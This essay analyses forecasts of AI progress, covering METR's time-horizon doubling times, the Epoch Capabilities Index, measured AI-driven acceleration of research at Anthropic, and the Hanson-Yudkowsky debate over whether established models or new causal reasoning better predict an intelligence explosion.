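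Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the leading models. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. The fitted line has a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Which doubling time?

METR (2026) recalculated the horizons in January with 228 tasks in an update called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time depends on which models the trend line includes and which tasks the models attempted.

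| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their original horizons in both columns. In the second row, progress looks considerably faster on the revised tasks, which lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. Between a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 two years later, the horizon grew 34-fold on the original tasks and 89-fold on the revised ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different trend.

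Later models have changed the figures again. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, using METR's results up to April 2026. After the February 2026 model releases, *AGI Progress Journal* reported 100 days for the period since 2024 and 45.5 days for the last six months. Very few leading models come out in six months, so one unusual result can greatly change that last figure.

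The newest horizons have also been the least certain. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

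METR also found in its March analysis that small changes in the method could change this estimate a lot. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. In another test, METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its score had improved, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve could drop more steeply on hard ones.

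In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update published in November, uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

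### From twelve hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues used a working month of 167 hours as a milestone, partly because new employees often start to become productive after about that long. Going from the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That would take until January 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or until February 2028 at 196 days. Moving the starting point from one end of its confidence interval to the other changes the date just as much.

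| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | May 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | June 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |

These dates show how much an extrapolation depends on its inputs, and they aren't forecasts. The dates in the last row have already passed. If the best models from later in 2026 reached only about a working week, then 66 hours was almost certainly too high for a model from February.

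If the reported week means 40 hours and applies to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times in seven months, or once every 121 days. That is slower than the trend since 2024 but faster than the trend since 2019. This estimate is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, and the earlier one could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Why did the trend get faster?

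A doubling time that gets shorter as the starting date gets later could mean either that the pace changed once, around 2024, or that progress has been accelerating all along. Suppose the horizon is now 5 hours. In the first account, it doubled every 240 days until two years ago and has doubled every 130 days since. In the second, each doubling has taken 10% less time than the one before, and the next will take 90 days.

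| Date | One break | Continuous acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years ago | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 4 years ago | 44 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 2 years ago | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1 year ago | 43 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Now | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| In 1 year | 35 hours | 150 hours |
| In 2 years | 250 hours | 290,000 hours |

The two accounts never differ by more than about 40% over the six years of data. METR's confidence intervals for single models often extend a factor of two in each direction. Much of this error affects all models alike, so it partly cancels when METR fits a trend, but a 40% difference would still be hard to detect. The horizon in the second account becomes infinite about six months after the last row.

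The faster pace may also be temporary. Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A fourth measure, of machine-learning problems on which companies had done less of this training, showed no acceleration. But it included only about a year of data from before the new training methods, so a change would have been hard to detect.

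Companies could at first expand reinforcement learning with little additional computation. If it uses 1% of a company's training computation, increasing it tenfold adds 9% to the total. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. If the faster trend came mainly from this expansion, the trend should slow as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training computation, unless companies find ways to use it more efficiently.

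Higher spending could have a similar effect. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much of the acceleration came from AI systems helping with the research. This matters for forecasts because investors can stop increasing their spending, while better AI systems would keep helping to build their successors.

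Some of the acceleration may come from how people measured the length of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues repeated their calculation with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the same period on METR's own tasks. The SWE-bench times were estimates for engineers who already knew the code. Compared with the times of METR's contractors, these estimates were too low, especially for the easiest problems. This made older models' horizons appear too short and the growth since then appear too fast.

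Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem in METR's 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems than shorter ones, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would pass through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, and its horizon would seem to accelerate.

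The leading models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so this effect could account for part of the apparent break, but not for the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The horizon therefore doubled about every 113 days, slower than the 89-day trend but much faster than every 196 days. With only two models and wide confidence intervals, this comparison is at most suggestive.

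### Exponential, superexponential and logistic fits

METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a logistic curve, because growth has not visibly slowed and early data can't show where a ceiling would be, though there may still be one.

The test against the hyperbola also covered only the period before most of the recent fast growth. Even then, Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend. They had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven leading models.

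The best-known superexponential forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before, as in the second column of the six-year example. Its chart showed AI systems succeeding on 80% of 4-hour tasks by the end of 2025.

In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. One commenter considered this strong evidence against the superexponential model and doubted that any AI model would have a horizon eight times as long that year. But according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. GPT-5's below-trend result was therefore weak evidence about progress over the next few months.

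The later reading doesn't confirm the superexponential model either, because the forecast for that date was higher. Naam notes that *AI 2027*'s fast scenario predicted that AI systems would handle months-long tasks by late 2026. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the most capable available models could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The scenario's growth was therefore too fast, at least for that period, but doubling times could still be shrinking more gradually. The leaders of the AI Futures Project have since revised their forecasts.

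### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost linearly since 2024, by about 14 to 15 points a year. Both results can describe the same progress because METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is also a straight line.

The similarity comes from how the two measures work. In METR's equation, the odds that a model succeeds at a task are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's time horizon and t is the time the task takes people, so the logarithm of the odds depends on the difference between log h and log t. Epoch's index similarly relates a model's success to the difference between its ability and a test's difficulty, but it estimates both from AI systems' scores, without timing people. If difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, a model's score on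 Epoch's index and the logarithm of its horizon would rise together.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of 15 points a year then implies a doubling every 122 days, and 14 points implies one every 130 days, close to METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Some agreement is expected, because the rule comes from the same models that METR measured.

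The index provides evidence against rapid continuous acceleration. In the six-year example, where each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the index's growth would have risen from about 11 points a year to 19 within the last two years if each doubling added five points. A single break around 2024 fits the index's nearly straight line over a similar period better than such rapid acceleration does, although a milder acceleration could also fit.

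This argument requires a one-point gain to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has such a scale.

### Do the measurements apply to real research?

METR's original tasks were self-contained and had answers that a computer could score. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that such tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. He concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace most knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far if a forecaster only wants to know how fast AI systems are improving. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier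 ones.

But none of those tasks was as messy as most real work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even if progress is exponential on programming tasks, the ability to choose what to research may follow a different curve or start improving much later.

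Data from inside AI companies point to much shorter horizons. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026.

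Much of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. In an experiment with METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's researchers estimate how long tasks would take them, accounting for this difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. It wouldn't explain why the internal horizon grew more slowly. The slower growth could reflect a real difference in progress, or researchers could be giving better models harder and vaguer work.

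Models with long horizons also haven't made large gains in METR's NanoGPT experiment. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each AI model could spend up to $10,000 trying to improve an already highly optimised version of the task. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

### What AI-led research adds

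The most direct evidence about how AI affects the pace of AI research comes from Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

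In METR's main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a smaller speed-up, of 1.5 or more in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in its later report on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

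The same scores also fit other curves. Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with the same steady pace before and after. The unreleased models are evidence against that reading, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, and found that this version matched the data quite well.

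Suppose that the earlier pace was 15 points a year and that five points double the time horizon. The three accounts then predict very different progress over the next year:

| Account of the past year | Points gained next year | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 15 | 8-fold |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 24 | 30-fold |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old pace | 29 | 52-fold |

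The estimated speedup also depends on other choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Naam instead attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors. A company that is catching up can improve at twice its old rate for a while even if the frontier is advancing no faster than before.

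METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. So even if progress was twice as fast throughout the year, AI assistance may not have been the main cause the whole time.

Employees reported far larger gains in their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The average was half that a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and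 individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

People may have overestimated how much the models helped them, but if a twelvefold gain in productivity only doubled the pace of progress, returns would diminish steeply. Assuming progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the power is 0.28, and doubling productivity again would make progress only 21% faster. With better measurements of productivity, the same calculation could show how strongly computing power or experiments limit research.

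The share of research that AI systems lead is a poor substitute for such measurements. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. But if AI systems did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, progress would be only a third faster. Research can also speed up without any change in who leads it, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up so far had come from AI assisting people.

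METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research in July.

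Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much, and promised the company would publish its own analysis.

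## Should forecasters rely on established models or build new causal ones?

When several curves fit the same measurements, a forecaster needs some other reason to trust one model over the rest. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what that reason should be in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" was their slang for an intelligence explosion that takes weeks or hours.) Hanson preferred models that had already worked in many familiar cases. Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI would change the causes of growth, so forecasters would have to reason about the new causes directly.

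Hanson reported that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long-term trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. Their largest disagreement was whether a single hand-programmed AI system would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Test near, apply far

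Yudkowsky dismissed some arguments from past trends as "surface" reasoning. Hanson replied in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that whether a feature matters depends on the purpose, using a hammer as an example.

| Purpose | Features that matter |
|---|---|
| Calculating the energy of a blow | Length, weight of the head, recoil |
| Estimating the cost of carrying it | Volume and mass |
| Judging the danger in a lightning storm | Length and conductivity |
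| Choosing a wall decoration | Texture and colour |
| Predicting when powered hammers will replace it | Cost, weight and human effort |

Whether one thing is a good guide to another depends on what is being predicted. A mask with colours similar to a hammer's is a good guide to how the hammer would look on a wall, but not to how hard it would be to carry. Similarly, a farm has little in common with an AI system, but the spread of farming might still be a good guide to how AI will affect growth. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speed-up in a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge. Economists had spent decades building and testing models of such systems.

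In "Test Near, Apply Far", he explained why he wanted the testing to come first. Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it on many similar short-term forecasts. Likewise, an astronomer who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the great voids in space should first look for some of it nearby.

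Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked before humans existed, and which abstractions an observer could have tested on earlier animals and then used to predict human intelligence. Hanson conceded that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to predict it decently. This seriously limits the rule, because Hanson uses the arrival of humans as one of his precedents for AI. But an observer who invented new abstractions might have done no better. Yudkowsky himself doubted that he would have foreseen squirrels from watching the first molecule that copied itself.

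In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson suggested testing an abstraction by applying it to concrete examples, looking for patterns in them, and checking whether related abstractions lead to the same conclusions. He called the lack of such testing his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He admitted that there is no general way to vet an abstraction, since each academic field has its own tests.

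One reader replied that respected experts had also run medicine before the twentieth century and physics before the seventeenth, and had been wrong about most things. This reader thought both fields improved through closer contact with experiments and proofs. The number of economists who have used a growth model therefore matters less than which of its assumptions their data could have disproved. Their data come from economies in which people did the research, so the data test assumptions about investment or education far better than assumptions about the speed of thought.

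### The weak inside view

In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky argued that the right forecasting method depends on the problem. He did not reject forecasts from past cases in general.

If people understand every part of a system precisely, they can calculate an outcome that has never happened before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. This is called the strong inside view. If a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic about it, the outside view works better. A company that estimates the length of a software project by planning each step will probably finish later than it expects, and would make a better estimate by checking how long its last twenty projects took.

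He thought self-improving AI fits neither description, because nobody can calculate its progress exactly and no past case has the same causes. Forecasters can therefore use only a weak inside view, in which they reason about the causes and draw loose conclusions where the arguments strongly favour one side.

For example, suppose computer chips were designed by minds a million times as fast as human engineers. Yudkowsky was confident that progress would speed up, but he wouldn't predict a doubling time or even an exponential curve. Computing power might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop. In another post, "Hard Takeoff", he explained that real progress would include jumps and bottlenecks, and that self-improvement would magnify even small irregularities.

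Yudkowsky was most suspicious of trends that people extend across a change in their causes. He wouldn't have bet against someone who in 2008 extended Moore's Law to 2015, because the engineers would still be human, but he distrusted extending it past the arrival of superintelligence. A section title in his 2013 report sets the outside view against the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a relationship in past data may break down when a new policy changes the behaviour that produced it.

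In 2008, Yudkowsky struggled to think of a historical case in which a surface trend and a causal argument had led to opposite predictions. His 2013 report describes one that comes close. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. They pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. Anyone relying on this pattern would have expected the same after the next step. Fermi predicted that the radiation would keep climbing, because each neutron would now lead to slightly more than one new neutron on average. The radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut down the reactor 28 minutes later.

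The average was only 1.0006. The growth was slow because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting these delayed neutrons, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

This case shows that a reliable pattern can end when a cause passes a threshold. But Fermi had a strong inside view, since he understood neutrons well enough to calculate roughly where the threshold was. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration, not as an analogy, and accepts that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make such a calculation. His qualitative argument supports the claim that faster researchers would speed up progress, but a forecast of an explosion within weeks or hours needs more support because it is a claim about timing.

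### Which past cases count as similar?

The outside view depends on choosing a reference class, the group of past cases whose record the forecaster uses. Any event belongs to many groups whose records can differ, and statisticians call the choice among them the reference class problem. Suppose a company's last twenty software projects took 10 months on average, but the three that used a new programming language took 18. If the next project also uses a new language, those three are closer comparisons but provide less data than all twenty.

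The posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged contain several possible classes for self-improving AI.

| Reference class | Past record | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps in long-run growth | Growth sped up with animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Much faster growth, probably worldwide |
| Teams that improve their own tools | Douglas Engelbart's team invented a great deal but displaced almost nothing | No single team takes over |
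| Business plans that promise explosive growth | Very few million-dollar investments earn billions | Most such forecasts fail |
| New kinds of search for better designs | All known life descends from one early replicator | One system could have an enormous effect |

Engelbart, a computing pioneer, proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building still better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart's team had almost ideal conditions for a small group to pull ahead of everyone else. He concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few important ones.

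Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" to compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI. Engelbart's inventions made his engineers only slightly faster at producing the next inventions. An AI system might instead improve the inventor itself. If that difference matters most, we can learn little about AI from Engelbart's record.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky argued that people assume much of their conclusion when they choose which events to group together. Someone who calls human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" has almost finished the argument. He contrasted two ways to predict what hemlock would do to Socrates. An observer could note that other people died after drinking it. A biochemist could work out that it would disrupt the connection between his nerves and muscles, even if no human had ever drunk it.

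Yudkowsky made a similar point about Hanson's toolkit. How hard a tool is to carry seems to depend on its shape as well as its volume and mass. A thin ten-foot pin has little volume or mass but is still awkward to carry, as people discover when they imagine putting it in the kit. He concluded that even people taking the outside view rely on causal reasoning to decide which similarities are important.

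A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's own category of "optimization process", which covers natural selection, human engineering and AI, was as broad as Hanson's "singularity". Grouping these three processes suggests that AI will differ from human engineering as sharply as human engineering differs from evolution, which is part of what Yudkowsky was trying to show.

Hanson answered that his abstractions came from research on economic growth and weren't an arbitrary list of events. This defends the growth models better than it defends the list. Economists have tested their models on many countries and industries, but that work doesn't show that the first animal brains belong in the same class as the industrial revolution.

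Hanson was less committed to his series of growth modes than the argument might suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, Hanson gave a probability of 1/4 to 1/2 that it would not continue roughly as before. He called this only one or two bits of surprise, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss.

The series therefore can't justify his figure of less than 1% for a sudden takeover by one AI system. Even if such a takeover were impossible while the series continued, keeping the total below 1% would require its probability if the series failed to be below 4% for a 1/4 chance of failure, or below 2% for a 1/2 chance. He needs separate support for the low figure, such as his argument that information now leaks more easily between competitors. He thought easier leaks were the main reason the leaders in farming and industry had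 gained a smaller advantage over their rivals than the first form of life had.

### If researchers had run on the computers of 1970

Yudkowsky's question about Moore's Law and researchers running on 1970 computers tests both established models and new causal ones. He also asked which abstractions Hanson would use to answer it and whether hundreds of researchers had vetted them.

Hanson relied on his 1998 model of machine labour, which he called an early and crude attempt. According to Yudkowsky's report, the world economy in this model doubles in a matter of months, so an established approach can lead to a dramatic forecast. Yudkowsky thought the model took the improvement of chips as given. If he was right, it can't show how faster researchers would affect that improvement.

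Yudkowsky's alternative was the thinking-speed model, which he also wrote as an equation. Let R(y) be the speed of computers after y years of research at human speed. While the researchers are human, research time and calendar time are the same, so the record shows R directly. If the researchers run on the newest chips, research time passes faster as computers improve:

dy/dt = R(y)

If R doubles every two years and starts at 1, y becomes infinite after 2.9 years. The simpler series of two years, one year, six months and so on gave four years because the researchers upgraded only after each full doubling.

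The equation also works for less regular progress. Suppose chip designers running 64 times as fast as people get stuck for ten years of their own research time. Outsiders would see a delay of only 57 days. Yudkowsky could therefore accept slowdowns, and even a final limit to chip speed, without changing the method.

He had added one causal assumption to the historical record, and thought this was no greater a departure from standard models than Hanson's own. He asked how many new terms someone could add to an old equation before it became "unvetted", and wanted Hanson to state the criterion so that both could apply it evenly. Otherwise, people might use the word only for models whose conclusions they disliked.

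Hanson never gave a rule that would settle this question. He said he was asking people to vet and validate abstractions, a lower standard than verifying them. He also objected that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest growth models include. This objection has some merit, because R combines everything that affects chip development, including factories and experiments. Yudkowsky assumed fast robots and sensors for this reason, and said the scenario was an illustration, not a realistic forecast.

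They came closer to agreement on whether a model should distinguish between speeding up researchers and adding more of them. Yudkowsky described science as a repeated process in which people choose the best ideas and build on them. A larger population produces more ideas to choose from in each round, while faster researchers get through more rounds.

Jones's idea production function can represent the difference between adding researchers and speeding up research. Multiplying the number of researchers by 100 initially raises the rate of discovery by a factor of only 100^λ, where λ is less than 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Making the whole research process 100 times as fast initially raises the rate by a factor of 100.

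| Change | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many researchers | 40 times the progress | 6.3 times |
| Everything in research 100 times as fast | 100 times | 100 times |
| Only thinking 100 times as fast, and experiments take half the time | 2 times | 2 times |

Speed therefore has the greatest effect if experiments speed up too. Economists' models of AI research combine the two methods in a similar way, by starting from an equation with a long record and changing who does the research. The equation makes the new assumption explicit, but that assumption still needs evidence, for example from the experiment on research teams that Cunningham and colleagues suggested.

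### The hockey-stick objection

Yudkowsky summed up his view as "flatline or FOOM". He expected an AI system's self-improvement to either run into a bottleneck or go extremely fast, because only a narrow range of growth rates would be easy for people to follow.

Hanson compared this to the sales forecasts of internet start-ups, which investors called hockey sticks because they stayed flat for a while and then shot upwards. A company might study many models of demand for its product. In some, sales grow slowly and investors lose most of their $1 million. In the rest, sales explode and investors make $2 billion. Even if the explosive models have only a 0.1% chance of being right, the expected payoff is $2 million. Hanson answered that very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions. Being able to think of models in which sales explode is little evidence of how often that happens.

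The share of models that lead to a singularity also depends on how the analyst describes them. If the growth exponent is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2, half of the models lead to a singularity. The same models can be described by how long each doubling takes relative to the last, which ranges from twice as long to half as long. If every value in this range is equally likely, only a third of the models lead to a singularity.

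Yudkowsky agreed that most AI systems wouldn't undergo an intelligence explosion, just as most start-ups don't become Microsoft or Google. But those companies did grow enormously, so other start-ups' false promises can't show that such growth is impossible. He also thought a single mind might not be limited by the poor incentives, regulation and difficulty of managing large organisations that hold back human economies.

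Hanson replied that people use up the easiest improvements first, whatever kind of system they are improving. He also pointed out that the economy already contains many self-reinforcing loops, and that these haven't usually led to explosive growth. For example, better transport lets companies serve larger markets and specialise more, and some of them then specialise in improving transport.

Yudkowsky considered these loops too weak to be good comparisons. He described someone with an income of $100,000 who buys a $10,000 bond paying $500 a year. The bond raises that person's income once, and total earnings still grow linearly. If the person keeps reinvesting the interest, the interest grows exponentially. To tell which kind of loop a system has, he proposed imagining a sudden gain and asking how much it changes later growth.

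Hanson asked where the line was between a tremendous effect and a small one, and Yudkowsky had no general number. Cunningham and colleagues use one, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which makes the disagreement about loops an empirical question.

The hockey-stick objection works well against anyone who argues from the variety of explosive models. But Hanson's estimate of how rare explosions are comes from business investments, nations and species, so it depends on a choice of reference class too. He added that the lack of any sign of alien life suggests explosive growth is rare, but that inference requires assumptions about how often intelligent life arises and whether we would notice it.

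### Ruling out return curves

Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side state which return curves history has falsified, which lets them argue without counting models. He describes three positions that people could state this way.

| Position | Assumed returns | Historical evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Exponentially more work brings only linear gains | Many search problems grow exponentially harder |
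| Combustion | Reinvestment keeps growth roughly exponential | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades |
| Explosion | Better minds can reinvest in themselves and speed up sharply | Hominin intelligence rose without ever longer periods of evolution |

The fizzle position is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose an AI system's gain is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. Starting with 1,000 units of work, it gains 6.908 units. Adding these to the original 1,000 raises the gain to 6.915, and repeating the process hardly changes it. To apply this model to intelligence, supporters of the fizzle position would have to explain why hominins didn't need exponentially more evolution for each new gain.

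Yudkowsky attributes the combustion position roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair. Its supporters would have to explain why the growth rate should stay near its old pattern when researchers can improve their own brains. Supporters of an explosion would have to explain why the great increase in resources devoted to science hasn't already produced one.

Both men could accept this kind of test because it checks new models against known cases, as Hanson wanted, while allowing for causes that have changed. However, they would have to agree on what each historical case implies about the curves, which is difficult for hominin evolution because nobody has measured the gains in ability. Several curves may also remain possible after a successful test.

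### Who made the better predictions?

We can also compare the methods by how well they worked. Hanson continued to argue from existing research in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a future economy run by emulations, detailed computer copies of human brains. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces fifteen of Hanson's arguments against an explosion in a single AI system. They include claims that the overall design of AI systems has mattered only modestly, that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress, and that society underfunds research but not vastly.

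A reader complained that the studies Hanson cited didn't support such strong statements, and Muehlhauser agreed. This is a weakness in how Hanson applied his method, since established findings can support a forecast only where they apply. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall thought Hanson was probably right about the explosion, but that the same style of argument had led Hanson to the shaky conclusion that brain emulation was likely within a century and AI was not.

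In 2023 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong scored predictions from the debate, looking for claims that each man had made repeatedly and on which strong evidence had since appeared. The winner on each claim was the man whose supporters would have been less surprised by what happened. Five questions seemed to have a fairly clear winner.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
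| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising approach to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system help others? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

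Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person. But the scorer noted that the computing power used in machine learning had doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, increasing about 65,000-fold. The scorer judged that Hanson had probably done a little better, and saw this as support for relying on abstractions that have already made successful predictions.

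Yudkowsky had reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. He said reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. Systems such as GPT-3 had simple designs and could handle many kinds of task, whereas Yudkowsky remembered Hanson expecting AI to need separate training for each field. The scorer searched the debate and couldn't find a clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalise so well. Yudkowsky also admitted he was surprised that AI systems had become much more capable with more computing power, without the self-improvement he had expected a fast gain to require.

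Readers also disagreed about individual results. Some thought Yudkowsky should win the question about sharing, because developers usually train new language models from scratch instead of combining old ones. The scorer had counted reusing parts of trained networks and merging closely related ones as sharing. Developers do both, but the original question was vague enough to allow either answer.

Three to two is the closest score possible with five questions, so it couldn't show that one forecaster was better even if every result were correct. The two questions about sharing also overlap, since both depended largely on whether developers would settle on similar designs.

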